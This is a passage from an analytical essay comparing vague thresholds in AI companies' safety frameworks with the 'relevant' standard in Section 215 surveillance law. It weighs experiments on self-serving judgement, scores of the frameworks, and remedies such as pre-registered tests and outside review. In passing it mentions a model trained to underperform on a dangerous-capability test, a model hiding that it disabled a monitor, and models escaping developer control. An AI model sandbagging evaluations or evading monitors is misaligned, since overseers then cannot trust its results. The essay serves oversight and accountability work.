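AI developers do not always interpret their thresholds in their own favour, and have also activated safeguards before they had shown that a model needed them. The government showed no similar caution in interpreting "relevant".

A weaker theory is that companies are cautious when caution demands little of them. GPT-5.3-Codex fits this well because OpenAI treated the model as High despite its doubts, but then read its framework as not requiring protections against the model itself. Anthropic's verdicts on Mythos 5 also fit, since it resolved its doubts about CB-1 in favour of safeguards it already had, and its doubts about CB-2 in favour of a finding that spared it from explaining a gap in its security.

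But OpenAI made two expensive decisions after the attack on Hugging Face, when leniency had become riskier for the company. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and it placed an earlier Astra model at Critical, which called for stronger protections during development. Cost may still explain these decisions if it includes the harm from another scandal, but a definition that broad could fit any decision and so explains very little. A better test would be to look at what a company does when safeguards are expensive and nobody is watching closely, although outsiders learn least in those cases.

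### Promises that a company can rewrite

A defender of the companies could object that a voluntary promise cannot be broken in the way a statute can. To collect everyone's phone records, the FBI had to persuade Congress to change Section 215 or persuade a court to read it broadly. Anthropic can rewrite its own policy whenever its board approves, so it seems to have no need to interpret the wording broadly.

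But a company may prefer reinterpreting a promise to rewriting it, because rewriting attracts attention. OpenAI could have amended its framework before it released GPT-5.3-Codex, but did not.

The objection is right that the two wrongs are different. The government took a decision that belonged to Congress when it stretched the meaning of "relevant", whereas a company that stretches its own promise misleads the employees, customers and officials who relied on the ordinary meaning. How serious that is depends on what the company led them to expect. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic reported that Anthropic employees had on more than a dozen occasions described the policy as binding, and argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky, answering another commenter, wrote that he had seen surprisingly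 few specifics about who had promised what.

The legal difference has also narrowed. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required major developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Johnston, quoted by Nolan, called this a low floor, since a company need only adopt a plan of its choice, follow it until the company changes it, and be honest about it. A strained reading of the plan is therefore more serious than a revision, because a company that revises its plan before departing from it has broken no rule.

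A company can also choose which of its promises become legally enforceable. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document written to comply with it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic confirms in its current policy that it handles such legal requirements separately. The objection is therefore stronger for Anthropic, whose most detailed promises remain voluntary, than for OpenAI, whose critics say that SB 53 makes its Preparedness Framework binding.

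The penalties are small in either case. Gallagher gives the maximum as $1 million per violation and reports that Anthropic was nearing $20 billion a year in revenue. At that rate, the company would take in $1 million in about 26 minutes. A public finding that it had broken the law would probably hurt it more than the fine.

### What the judges added

Critics of the companies could object that the comparison makes AI frameworks look better than they are. Under Section 215, the government had to convince federal judges, who could refuse an application or attach conditions, and the NSA had to answer to the court when it broke the search rules. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic, by contrast, "will effectively be grading its own homework" until more independent reviewers exist.

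The judges mostly influenced how the NSA used the records. They restricted searches and demanded reports, but accepted the government's reading of "relevant" for as long as the programme lasted, partly because hardly anyone argued against it. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's 2013 opinion, Judge Eagan treated phone companies' right to challenge an order as a safeguard that helped justify the low standard. She also noted that no recipient of any Section 215 order had ever used that right.

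The court's approval also gave the reading of "relevance" an authority that a company's assessment of itself lacks. The government could tell members of Congress that judges had repeatedly approved the programme. When OpenAI declares that its safeguards comply with its own framework, nobody has to defer to it, and critics can dispute the claim the same day.

An outside reviewer is therefore less useful if it hears only one side or has no authority over the meaning of the words. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it has followed its policy, but this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". It could catch a Risk Report that came out late, but probably not one that used a strained reading of "significantly". The external reviews of Risk Reports go further, since reviewers assess the reasoning and can publish their disagreements. Anthropic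 must commission one only if it concludes that a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the public report omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The main trigger therefore depends on one of the judgments that outsiders would most want to check.

### What one failure can show

In the phone programme, lawyers and judges interpreted the ordinary word "relevant" so broadly that it excluded almost nothing, and they kept that interpretation for years without anyone needing to act in bad faith. A vague threshold in a company's AI safety framework could fail in the same way, even if the people who apply it are honest and careful.

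But the programme is very weak evidence of how often AI developers fail in this way. Suppose one person thinks one threshold verdict in ten is self-serving, and another thinks nine in ten are. The history of Section 215 fits both views equally well, so it should not change either person's mind. The programme is also famous because it went wrong. Lawyers apply the word "relevant" to ordinary subpoenas every day, and few people write about the cases where they do it sensibly.

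The known AI cases have the same selection problem. The Midas Project looks for companies that weaken or violate their policies, so its list cannot show how many verdicts were sound. Companies also tend to announce their precautions. To estimate how often they interpret thresholds in their own favour, independent reviewers would have to re-decide every verdict from a given period, using the evidence behind each one. The companies have not released most of that evidence.

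## Whether vague terms help judgement or invite self-serving readings

Nobody can yet count how often AI developers interpret their thresholds in their own favour, but researchers have studied the same problem in other fields. Economists have worked out when it costs less to leave a term vague than to define it precisely, and psychologists have tested how people interpret facts and rules when they have something to gain.

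### When it pays to leave a term open

The classic economic analysis is Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule takes more work to write because somebody has to decide in advance what people should do. A standard takes more work each time it comes up, because the people it binds have to guess what it requires or pay for advice, and a judge has to work out the answer afterwards. Rules therefore usually take less work overall for things that happen often, such as driving, while standards take less for things that are rare or vary widely from case to case.

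Suppose a company could replace "significant uplift" with an exact figure, but would need $30 million of laboratory trials to choose a sensible one. If the vague wording adds $2 million of expert time to each verdict, the exact figure pays for itself after 15 verdicts. If better models make it obsolete after six, the company will have spent $30 million to save $12 million. (All these figures are invented.)

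This is a good argument for flexibility, but it is weaker for an industry than for one company. If twelve developers shared the trials and each reached six verdicts, the exact figure would save $144 million at the same cost of $30 million. A company that can't afford to define a term alone may therefore have good reason to define it with its competitors.

Kaplow also separates when a decision is made from how detailed it is. A legislature can write a detailed rule, such as a speed limit that drops in fog, so the common objection that rules are crude doesn't apply to all of them. When a company finds that one fixed number doesn't suit all its models, it could replace the number with several numbers instead of a vague adjective, provided it knows enough to choose them.

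The analysis fits AI safety frameworks poorly. It assumes that everyone knows what compliance costs, but a developer usually knows far better than outsiders how expensive a safeguard would be. Under an open standard, the developer can exaggerate that cost and conclude that a cheaper safeguard is adequate. The analysis also assumes that someone like a judge eventually settles what the standard means. In court, later judges follow earlier decisions, so a standard gradually becomes more like a rule, but a company isn't bound by its decision on one model when it judges the next.

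### Publishing early and revising

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends vague commitments for a different reason, that the alternative may be to have none for decades. Nuclear regulators can quantify a power plant's risk partly because they concentrate on a limited set of accidents, those that damage the reactor core. Drug regulators can measure a medicine's effect on health outcomes they chose beforehand. Nobody could do the same for AI and biological weapons in 2024, because there were no incidents to count and no clearly dangerous systems to study. By the time such systems exist, the risk may already be serious.

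He therefore compares early commitments to a "minimum viable product", a rough first version that a company releases so it can find and fix the faults. He expects these commitments to be vague and poorly justified at first. He suggests that critics focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often a company revises its framework and whether it lists the open questions and eventually resolves them.

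In February 2026, after leading the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, Karnofsky wrote that binding commitments had been harder to get right than he had thought. If a commitment turns out to take a lot of work and add little safety, staff may meet its literal terms while ignoring its purpose, and they have less time for more important work. He now prefers ambitious but achievable targets. He also thinks that policies which look "frustratingly vague" can have a large effect inside a company.

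Anthropic does very well on frequency of revision. The changelog in its current policy lists nine versions published between September 2023 and July 2026. The first revision came almost thirteen months after the original, while the last five versions all appeared within five months. But frequent revision can improve a policy or steadily weaken it, and the number of versions doesn't show which has happened.

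A company can improve a rule through revision only if it notices when the rule fails. Software companies can release unfinished products because users complain when something breaks. If a company sets a threshold for biological weapons too high, nobody complains, and the company may learn of its mistake only after an attack. If it sets the threshold too low, customers soon complain that its filters block harmless requests. A company that responds sensibly to all the feedback it gets will therefore tend to loosen its safeguards.

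Karnofsky's own examples fit this. He credits the policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak (trick into giving forbidden help). Researchers prioritized the necessary filters largely because of the policy, which also helped many departments work towards the same goal, though he isn't sure the result was worth all the effort. Failures in this case are easy to see, because testers can attack a filter and quickly find out whether it works.

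The security requirement was less clear. According to Karnofsky, some people at Anthropic believed that the ASL-3 standard required stopping even sophisticated technical employees with authorised access from stealing a model's weights, and others believed it did not. People in the same company were therefore working towards different goals. Karnofsky considered the stricter goal unrealistic in the time available. He thought Anthropic probably met the easier one even without one of its main new measures, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. Anthropic built the limit anyway, so the easier reading did not stop it from doing more than that reading required.

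The company also has to accept some disadvantage when it loosens a rule. Suppose that over several years staff propose ten changes that would tighten the policy and ten that would loosen it, all for equally good reasons. If management accepts five of the stricter changes and nine of the looser ones, it has loosened the policy four more times than it has tightened it. Each of the fourteen changes could be defensible, and an outsider who checked them one by one might find nothing wrong.

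Anthropic did face difficulty and criticism over version 3.0. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before it took effect, and called the process "very long and effortful". Critics such as Mowshowitz accused the company of breaking promises. Karnofsky would like somewhat less friction next time, and he wants people to judge each revision on its merits without assuming that loosening a commitment is bad. That would be reasonable if outsiders could judge the merits well, but they often lack the evidence, so a general suspicion of loosening is one of the few ways they can discourage it.

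Companies that give less explanation for weakening their frameworks may also face fewer consequences. Stelling and colleagues, of the research organisation SaferAI, compared successive versions of two other frameworks and found weaker wording without a clear justification. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI research "substantially accelerating" from its 2020–2024 rate, and gave a doubling as an example. The next version removed the example and the dates, and referred only to "historical rates". xAI changed several commitments from "would" to "may". It also dropped specific capability thresholds that had been in its draft framework, a month after releasing Grok 4, whose cyber capabilities exceeded them.

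This doesn't prove that the companies acted in bad faith, since the old figures may have been poorly chosen. But a company that quietly deletes a number gives critics much less to examine than Anthropic did when it published its reasons, which drew long, detailed criticism.

### How people interpret evidence when they have a stake

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews the best-known experiments on self-serving judgement. They use a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. The researchers randomly assigned students, including law students, to play the motorcyclist or the driver, and gave both sides the same case file. Before negotiating, each student privately predicted what a judge had awarded, with a cash bonus for an accurate guess, and wrote down what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement.

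Students playing the motorcyclist predicted an award about $14,500 higher than students playing the driver, and their idea of a fair settlement was about $17,700 higher. The students were probably not just posturing, because a biased prediction could cost them the bonus.

In a later version, some of the students learned which side they were on only after reading the file. The gap between the two sides' predictions was about $6,900 for these students, compared with $18,600 for those who knew their side first. The share of pairs who failed to settle was 6%, compared with 28%. Much of the bias seems to have arisen while people were reading the evidence. Like the students who knew their side first, the staff who assess an AI model know which company they work for before they read the evidence.

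Babcock and Loewenstein also describe a survey of professionals, who may behave differently from students playing a role for an hour. Researchers asked the presidents of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which districts were comparable to their own for setting salaries. Both groups knew the local schools well, but "comparable" is a vague term, and the unions listed districts where average salaries were about $700 a year higher than in the districts the boards listed. Strikes were more common where the two lists differed more.

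This study is probably the closest of these to a company choosing a baseline for uplift, because in both cases experienced people decide what to compare something with when the answer affects their organisation. However, the difference was only about 3% of a salary, and published figures limited how far anyone could plausibly skew the comparison. A company choosing the baseline for a new kind of test has fewer such limits.

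Haisley and Weber (2010) tested the effect of ambiguity more directly in *Self-serving interpretations of ambiguity in other-regarding behavior*. Participants chose how to divide money with a stranger. The selfish option gave the chooser more and left the stranger with a lottery that paid little or nothing. Participants chose the selfish option more often when the lottery's odds were unknown than when they knew the odds were even.

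This is surprising because people usually dislike bets with unknown odds, so participants should have thought the ambiguous lottery was worse for the stranger. They seem to have persuaded themselves that it wasn't so bad. The effect weakened when they had already considered ambiguous lotteries in a setting where they had no reason to favour them.

A company in Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity" also has to judge how bad an unknown risk to other people is, while knowing fairly well what it would lose by delaying. However, the people in the experiment chose alone, for small sums, and did not have to justify themselves. An AI company's experts discuss their verdicts with colleagues and often publish their reasons, which should make careless excuses harder. But those colleagues usually work for the same company and may own shares in it, and skilled people are better at finding arguments for what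 they already want to believe. The experiments are good evidence that honest people can be biased in this way, but they don't show how large the bias is in a team of specialists.

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic wrote version 3.0 partly to weaken its own incentive to avoid positive findings, and did so by making them less burdensome. That should help the company judge more honestly, but it also means a positive finding leads to less action.

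### When a vague standard made people more careful

In an accounting experiment reported in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011) asked experienced financial executives to decide how a company should report a lease. The company had a reason to keep the lease off its balance sheet, where it would have counted as debt. Some executives applied a precise standard and others a less precise one. Those with the less precise standard were less likely to keep the lease off the balance sheet, which is the opposite of what critics of vague terms might expect.

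A precise threshold lets people stay just below it. US accounting rules once required a company to report a lease as debt if it ran for at least 75% of the asset's useful life. A company could avoid this by leasing a machine with a ten-year life for 7.4 years. If the standard instead applied to leases covering "the major part" of the machine's life, the company could still argue that 7.4 years falls short, but an auditor or a court might disagree.

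AI developers could exploit precise thresholds in a similar way. If a framework required stronger safeguards for any model that scored at least 50% on a test of biological knowledge, a company could release a model that scored 49% without them, or train a model to do badly on the test without making it less useful to an attacker. With a vague threshold, someone could at least object that the model was dangerous anyway.

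The executives in this experiment resemble AI company leaders more than students do, because they were professionals applying a technical standard on behalf of a firm. But they were used to being second-guessed. Finance chiefs who interpret a vague accounting standard too generously can face auditors, regulators and angry shareholders, and they are careful because they can't be sure in advance which interpretation those people will accept.

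Most AI developers decide for themselves what "significant" means, so they have little reason to fear being second-guessed. California's law may add some pressure, though its fines are small. The accounting result is compatible with the bargaining experiments because it supports vague terms when somebody else will later decide what they meant, while the experiments show what can happen when people interpret the evidence for themselves.

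### How much the written frameworks leave open

Stelling and colleagues measured how specific the twelve published frameworks are by scoring them against 65 criteria. Each criterion had a checklist and a score from 0% to 100%. One criterion was whether the company said how often it would test its models.

The total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A perfect score would represent an ideal that no AI company has reached, so 18% doesn't mean that a company does only 18% of what it should.

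The companies did especially badly at defining their risk tolerance, the largest risk they are willing to accept. All twelve scored below 25%. Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. xAI named an amount of harm, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack, but no company stated both an amount of harm and the probability of it that they would accept. None described how it had set its tolerance.

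Companies can call very different levels of risk "acceptable" if they don't state a probability. One company might accept a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a thousand people, and another might accept a 1 in 100 chance, which is a hundred times as much risk.

A company can choose how much risk it will accept even when it can't measure the risk it is taking, just as a family can set a holiday budget before it knows the prices. So a defender would be only partly right to reply that a published figure would be false precision because nobody can estimate these probabilities well. The company's staff could still use the figure to judge how strong their evidence had to be.

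Judging by the scores, scientific uncertainty also seems to explain only some of the vagueness. A company that copied the best existing commitment on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. It would score 75% in risk governance, which covers things such as who decides and who checks the decision, compared with a median of 20%. It would score only 39% in risk analysis, which includes thresholds and tolerances. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

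Testing frequency is a simple example. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set a schedule based on both elapsed time and growth in computing power, and received full marks. Naver, a South Korean internet company, promised new tests every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on this criterion, although setting a schedule requires no scientific breakthrough.

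But smaller companies may find such promises easier to make. Companies outside the leading five scored highest on 16 of the 65 criteria. That could mean that the leaders could learn from them, or that a company with less capable models can promise a great deal because it doesn't expect to have to keep those promises soon.

The study has important limits as evidence about self-serving readings because it covers what companies wrote in their frameworks, not what they did. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a published report on the model) although its framework promised to share evaluation results. A company with careful staff would score badly if its document was short. A company could also score well with a detailed document that it ignored, or with a precise threshold that was far too high.

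The researchers deliberately gave lower scores to discretionary wording such as "may consider". That is sensible in a study of how well outsiders can hold companies to their commitments. The low scores show how much discretion the companies have kept, but they can't show that discretion leads to worse decisions.

Scoring also involves judgement. One researcher first scored three of the four areas, another scored governance, and two more reviewed the results. If all 65 criteria counted equally, raising a company from 25% to 50% on one criterion would add about 0.4 points to its total (25 ÷ 65), so three such changes could reverse the order of Anthropic and OpenAI. The criteria have different weights, but small differences in the ranking still mean little. It would take far more changes to make the median look high.

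The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, which came third with 24%. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in this study, but AI Lab Watch, which judges a wider range of conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Anthropic's score is for the policy it replaced in February 2026.

### When vagueness helps and when it harms

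Whether a vague term helps depends mostly on who will interpret it and how soon they will find out if they were wrong. The table compares three terms on both points and on whether anyone could have chosen an exact figure instead.

| | "The major part" of a machine's life | "Relevant", for phone records | "Significant uplift", in biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was an exact figure available? | Yes, 75% | No obvious one | No well-founded one yet |
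| Who could reject a strained reading? | Auditors, regulators and courts | A court that heard only the government | Usually nobody outside the company |
| How soon would a mistake show? | Often within a few years | Only after a leak | Possibly not before an attack |

Vague terms help most when cases are rare and differ from one another, and when whoever decides them has no stake in the result. The accounting standard shows that having a disinterested decision-maker can matter even when an exact figure is available. The unsettled science is a good reason to keep "significant uplift" vague, but the company that applies the term gains from a lenient reading.

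The effect of a vague term also depends on whether it adds a duty or removes one. If a framework requires safeguards for any model that scores above 50% on a test, "and for any other model that seems dangerous", a company that reads the vague part too narrowly still has to obey the exact part, and a broad reading adds protection. If the framework instead requires safeguards above 50% "unless the additional risk is not significant", a broad reading of the exception reduces protection and can cancel the whole rule.

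Vagueness is hardest to justify in commitments about a company's own procedures, where scientific uncertainty is a poor excuse. A company may not know how much uplift is dangerous, but it does know whether it tests its models every three months and who can overrule the person in charge.

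## Ways to limit how far a term can stretch

Anyone who applies "relevant" or "significant uplift" has to decide what unit to judge, what to compare it with, how much is enough and what counts as proof. Drafters can limit how far such a term stretches by settling some of these questions in advance or by giving the decision to someone with no stake in it. Legislators and AI developers have tried both, but none of their methods settles all four questions, so an interpreter who loses the argument about one can often shift it to another.

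### The second condition in the USA FREEDOM Act

The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 kept the word "relevant" in Section 215 but added a second condition. From 29 November 2015, the FBI could get business records under that section only by naming a "specific selection term", such as a person, an account or a phone number. A judge could still find a phone company's whole database relevant, but the FBI could no longer ask for all of it.

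This settled most of the dispute about the unit but less of the dispute about the degree, because the act let the government collect phone records up to two steps out from an approved number. If each number has 75 contacts and none overlap, as in the earlier example, one search reaches 5,700 numbers. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Opinion and Order* (2015), the government had approval to search from 161 numbers and other identifiers in 2014. At 5,700 each, those searches would reach about 918,000 numbers. That is far fewer than the numbers of nearly everyone, but hardly any would belong to suspects.

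The condition also depends on what counts as a selection term. The emptywheel blog post *The Second Circuit Attempts to Reassert Its Non-Definition of Relevant* (2015) argued that the act explicitly ruled out company names only for communications firms. The FISC might therefore accept the name of a bank, which is specific but selects every customer. The new system also had a more basic fault, which was that phone companies sent the NSA some call records it had no authority to receive. In June 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting all the call records it had obtained under the system for this reason.

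The act did not settle what "relevant" means, and two courts soon drew opposite conclusions from it. The FISC let bulk collection resume in June 2015, and it had a good argument from the text for doing so. Congress had banned a similar kind of bulk collection immediately, but had delayed this ban until November and preserved the government's existing authority in the meantime. But the court went further and concluded that Congress had clearly approved the programme until November, and with it "the conception of relevance on which it depends".

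Congress may have allowed the transition period to give the NSA time to build the replacement, so the period doesn't show that Congress considered the existing program lawful. Similarly, a landlord may give an unlawful tenant six months to leave only to avoid the trouble of an immediate eviction.

In October 2015, Judge Lynch's court claimed the opposite, that Congress had "endorsed our understanding of the key term 'relevance'". emptywheel doubted this too, because Congress had kept the word and added limits without saying it was overriding the FISC's definition. emptywheel's account seems the most accurate, and it means that "relevant" could still be stretched in other laws that have no second condition.

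### Someone to argue the other side

The act also required the FISC to appoint an outside adviser for novel or significant questions, unless the court found this "not appropriate". An adviser gives the judge a reason to consider the narrower answers to the four questions, but doesn't settle any of them.

In the June 2015 case, an early test, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court found that the application raised a novel or significant question. But the list of eligible advisers was still empty, so the court ruled that an appointment under the clause covering such questions was not appropriate. It instead used a discretionary clause to accept arguments from Ken Cuccinelli and the advocacy group FreedomWorks, but refused their requests for more briefs and a hearing, citing its duty to act quickly.

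The advisers lost, but the court had to answer them in writing. For example, it disputed the Second Circuit's view that the records were being stored for some hypothetical future inquiry, reasoning that every search compared a suspect's number with the whole database. The 2006 order apparently contained no such reasoning. This is weak evidence about how much difference advisers make, because it is a single case, they arrived nine years late and the programme was about to end anyway.

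To prevent another secret interpretation, the act requires the government to review the court's significant opinions for release and publish as much as practicable. If an opinion has to stay secret, the government must publish a summary of the interpretation. The weak point is that officials review the opinions themselves and decide which interpretations are "significant".

### Numbers that nobody could check

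A number sets an exact limit and makes a breach easy to see. Anthropic's first policy required new tests every three months. In an October 2024 review of its record, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest tests three days late and said staff had used the extra time to better draw out the model's abilities. It then extended the interval to six months.

A delay of three days in three months probably did no harm. The specific number was still useful, because the company had to report and explain a slip that nobody would have noticed under a promise to test "regularly". Anthropic said it lengthened the interval because the old one made teams put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. That is a fair complaint, but a longer interval gives dangerous abilities more time to grow between tests. An ability that doubled every four months (an invented rate) would grow by a factor of about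 1.7 in three months and 2.8 in six. Anthropic could instead have kept the interval and allowed a short delay whenever it published a reason.

The policy's sixfold buffer failed for a different reason: it set the size of the safety margin but not how to prove that the margin existed. The buffer was meant to let a model grow about six times in scale before it reached a threshold. Anthropic admitted that in one area its tests were not explicitly designed to establish this. To check the buffer, staff would have had to predict how a much larger model would perform, which their methods could not do with confidence. They relied instead on rough predictions and on what they had observed so far.

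Anthropic concluded from the review that its policies needed more flexibility and that it needed to track compliance better. The buffer supports the need for flexibility, because tracking could not have made it measurable. The late tests are better evidence of the need to improve tracking.

Anthropic now puts many of its exact goals in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it can revise more easily. The current policy describes them as public goals and "not hard commitments", and Anthropic promises to try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't achieve it. In April 2026 it reported that it had met two goals, and it replaced one of them, launching ambitious security research projects, with more detailed targets. Outsiders can still see whether Anthropic met a goal, which is the main advantage of using a number, but the only consequence of missing one is some embarrassment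 for the company.

xAI's cut-off for lying is whether a model lies more than half the time on the MASK benchmark, which anyone with access can run. This specifies how much lying is too much and how to test for it, but it counts answers in a test, whereas people mostly care about the harm a lie could do. Two models that each lie in 40% of cases get the same score, even if one exaggerates its knowledge of films and the other conceals that it has switched off a monitor. xAI has also left itself room to ignore its numbers, since the wording that METR quotes says only that xAI "may utilize" these thresholds and metrics.

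### Fifty people or a billion dollars

A lawmaker can set a numerical threshold for the harm instead of for the test. In autumn 2026, Anthropic showed members of Congress a draft federal bill, the AEGIS Act. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

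Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could do nothing about fraud or a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. Where to set the threshold is a political choice, and any number would exclude some harms. The number also leaves several questions open.

A numerical threshold for deaths can still leave open how much of the harm the model has to cause. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the draft mirrors language in California laws such as SB 53, which covers a risk that a model will "materially contribute" to deaths or damage. Suppose 60 people die in a biological attack. The attackers used a model to solve two of their twelve technical problems, and relied on textbooks and a bribed laboratory technician for the rest. The deaths would exceed a threshold of 50,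 but people could still disagree about whether the model's contribution was material, much like the dispute over "significant uplift".

A 90% chance of killing 40 people could never meet the threshold, though it means 36 expected deaths. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 100,000 people means 100 expected deaths, but it would meet the threshold only if a judge counted such a small chance as an imminent risk. The word "imminent" is a particular problem for biological weapons, which may take a year or more to make. A judge might not consider the danger imminent until an attacker had nearly finished, when suspending the model would do little good.

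The draft does better on who decides. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers and their models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. No other agency could suspend a model, which would apparently rule out orders like the one against Fable 5 in June, when Anthropic received no details of the government's concern. This would protect developers from arbitrary orders, but even an official with good evidence would have to persuade a judge.

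Under the proposal, developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who hopes to be hired again would still have some reason to be lenient. CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House. On 5 November, the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described Anthropic's bill as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals.

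### Choosing the tests before seeing the results

A company can also limit its discretion by writing down which tests will count, and what scores would be alarming, before it runs them. Hong and colleagues did this with the main measure in their laboratory trial.

Suppose a model is dangerous, but each of five tests has an independent 30% chance of making it look safe. If the company has to name one test in advance, it has a 30% chance of a reassuring result. If it can run all five and then decide which is most informative, it has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of getting at least one reassuring result. Staff could choose that result without lying, because they can find sincere reasons to trust one test more than another.

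Anthropic's first policy relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024, the company dropped this approach and relied instead on a general argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said that fixed tests might miss new dangers or raise false alarms, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. In March 2025, it also dropped its commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had built models at the current one.

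These are good reasons not to commit to a test years ahead, but a company can still commit to its tests a week ahead, when it already knows which ones are best. It could send the plan to an outside reviewer, or publish a digital fingerprint of the file, which would reveal nothing dangerous now and would later prove that nobody had altered the plan.

A fixed plan mostly settles what counts as proof, and it can settle the comparison and the degree if it names a baseline and a cut-off. It fails if the company chooses easy tests, or if staff have already seen how an early version of the model performs. It could also lead people to ignore a danger that no listed test covers. The company can avoid that by treating the plan as a minimum. A bad score on a listed test would then always call for safeguards, and other evidence could justify adding safeguards but not removing them. The company would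 sometimes apply safeguards to a harmless model, which is a drawback if they are expensive.

### Publishing each interpretation

Anthropic has to publish changes to its policy's text, but not new interpretations of it. Before October 2024, for example, staff replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy named for testing autonomy with tests they thought were better. Anthropic later acknowledged that, on one reading, an ambiguous passage also required it to update the policy. It said it would clarify ambiguities proactively.

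A company could keep a public log of its decisions about what terms mean, with a date and a reason for each. For example, it might write that "long-range autonomy" means completing a week's work without help, and that staff chose a week because monitoring would probably catch a problem within that time. If OpenAI had published an entry like this before it had GPT-5.3-Codex's test results, critics could have disputed the definition without guessing at the company's motives.

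A company can use a log to settle any of the four questions, but only as precisely as it writes the entry. Past entries would also work something like a court's precedents. The company could still depart from an earlier interpretation, but everyone would see that it had.

California's SB 53 requires a weaker form of this. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. A company could therefore weaken a threshold, release a model and explain the change almost a month later. It could also argue that the change wasn't material, or that it had only interpreted the existing wording.

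### Outside review that starts with the company's own verdict

An outside reviewer can check how a company answered all four questions if the company has to show the reviewer its decision. But as the comparison with the FISC showed, the main trigger for a full review at Anthropic is the company's own conclusion that a model has crossed its automated research threshold.

A company's verdict that a model falls short of the threshold is the most likely to be self-serving, and it also avoids the review. Suppose a company judges ten models, three of which have crossed a threshold, and it recognises only two of the three (these figures are invented). The reviewers see only the two positive verdicts and agree with both. The company can truthfully claim that outside experts have never disputed its verdicts, although none of them examined the one it got wrong.

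A finding about biological weapons wouldn't trigger a review either, because the trigger covers only automated research. Even if Anthropic had decided that Mythos 5 crossed CB-2, the policy wouldn't have required an outside opinion.

The rest of the clause is much stronger. The reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers cannot have close personal ties to anyone there. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers see a nearly unredacted report and can publish what they like, including criticism of the company, except for confidential details. But their review may come too late to affect a decision. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and asks for comments within 30 days, so they could publish 37 days after the board receives it. By then the chief executive has already approved the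 report.

Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request a review of any Risk Report, which partly fixes the trigger. But the trust has to suspect a problem first, and it can ask for a private review whose conclusions outsiders never see. Employees can also raise concerns, though fewer of them now have the full text. Anthropic had promised to share unredacted reports with all staff who have regular clearance, but in July it changed this to at least 200 people, citing the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth.

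A simple remedy would be to review a random sample of negative verdicts. If reviewers examined one in four, they would have a 76% chance (1 − 0.75⁵) of seeing at least one of five negative verdicts that a company had reached by strained readings. The company would not know in advance which verdicts it would have to defend. Most developers are far from allowing such review. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies a score of zero on the involvement of even their own internal auditors.

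### Making companies keep their own promises

SB 53 binds large developers to thresholds they write themselves. Only California's attorney general can seek the fines of up to $1 million per violation, because private parties have no right to sue over noncompliance, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Stelling and colleagues add that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

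That uncertainty matters most for vague promises. If a company promises to test its models every three months and tests them after five, the attorney general can prove a breach from the dates alone. If it promises safeguards for models that give "significant uplift", the attorney general has to prove what "significant" meant and that the model reached that level. The law therefore makes exact promises riskier for companies than vague ones, and a cautious company lawyer might recommend removing the dates and numbers.

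SB 53 does define "catastrophic risk", using the same figures as the AEGIS draft. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a Spanish-language summary, also lists expert-level help with weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and escape from human control. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic uses the phrase in its "plain meaning" of the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence, rather than adopting this or any other statutory definition. It deals with the legal definition in separate documents.

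There is a reasonable case for leaving the number out of the policy, since a policy about threats to humanity might lose its focus if it also had to cover every risk to 51 people. But it means that Anthropic attaches a number to "catastrophic risk" only where the law requires one. Its draft bill would have judges apply that number to every major developer. An attack that would kill 200 people clearly meets the legal definition, but Anthropic could argue either way under its own policy.

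### Enforcement so far

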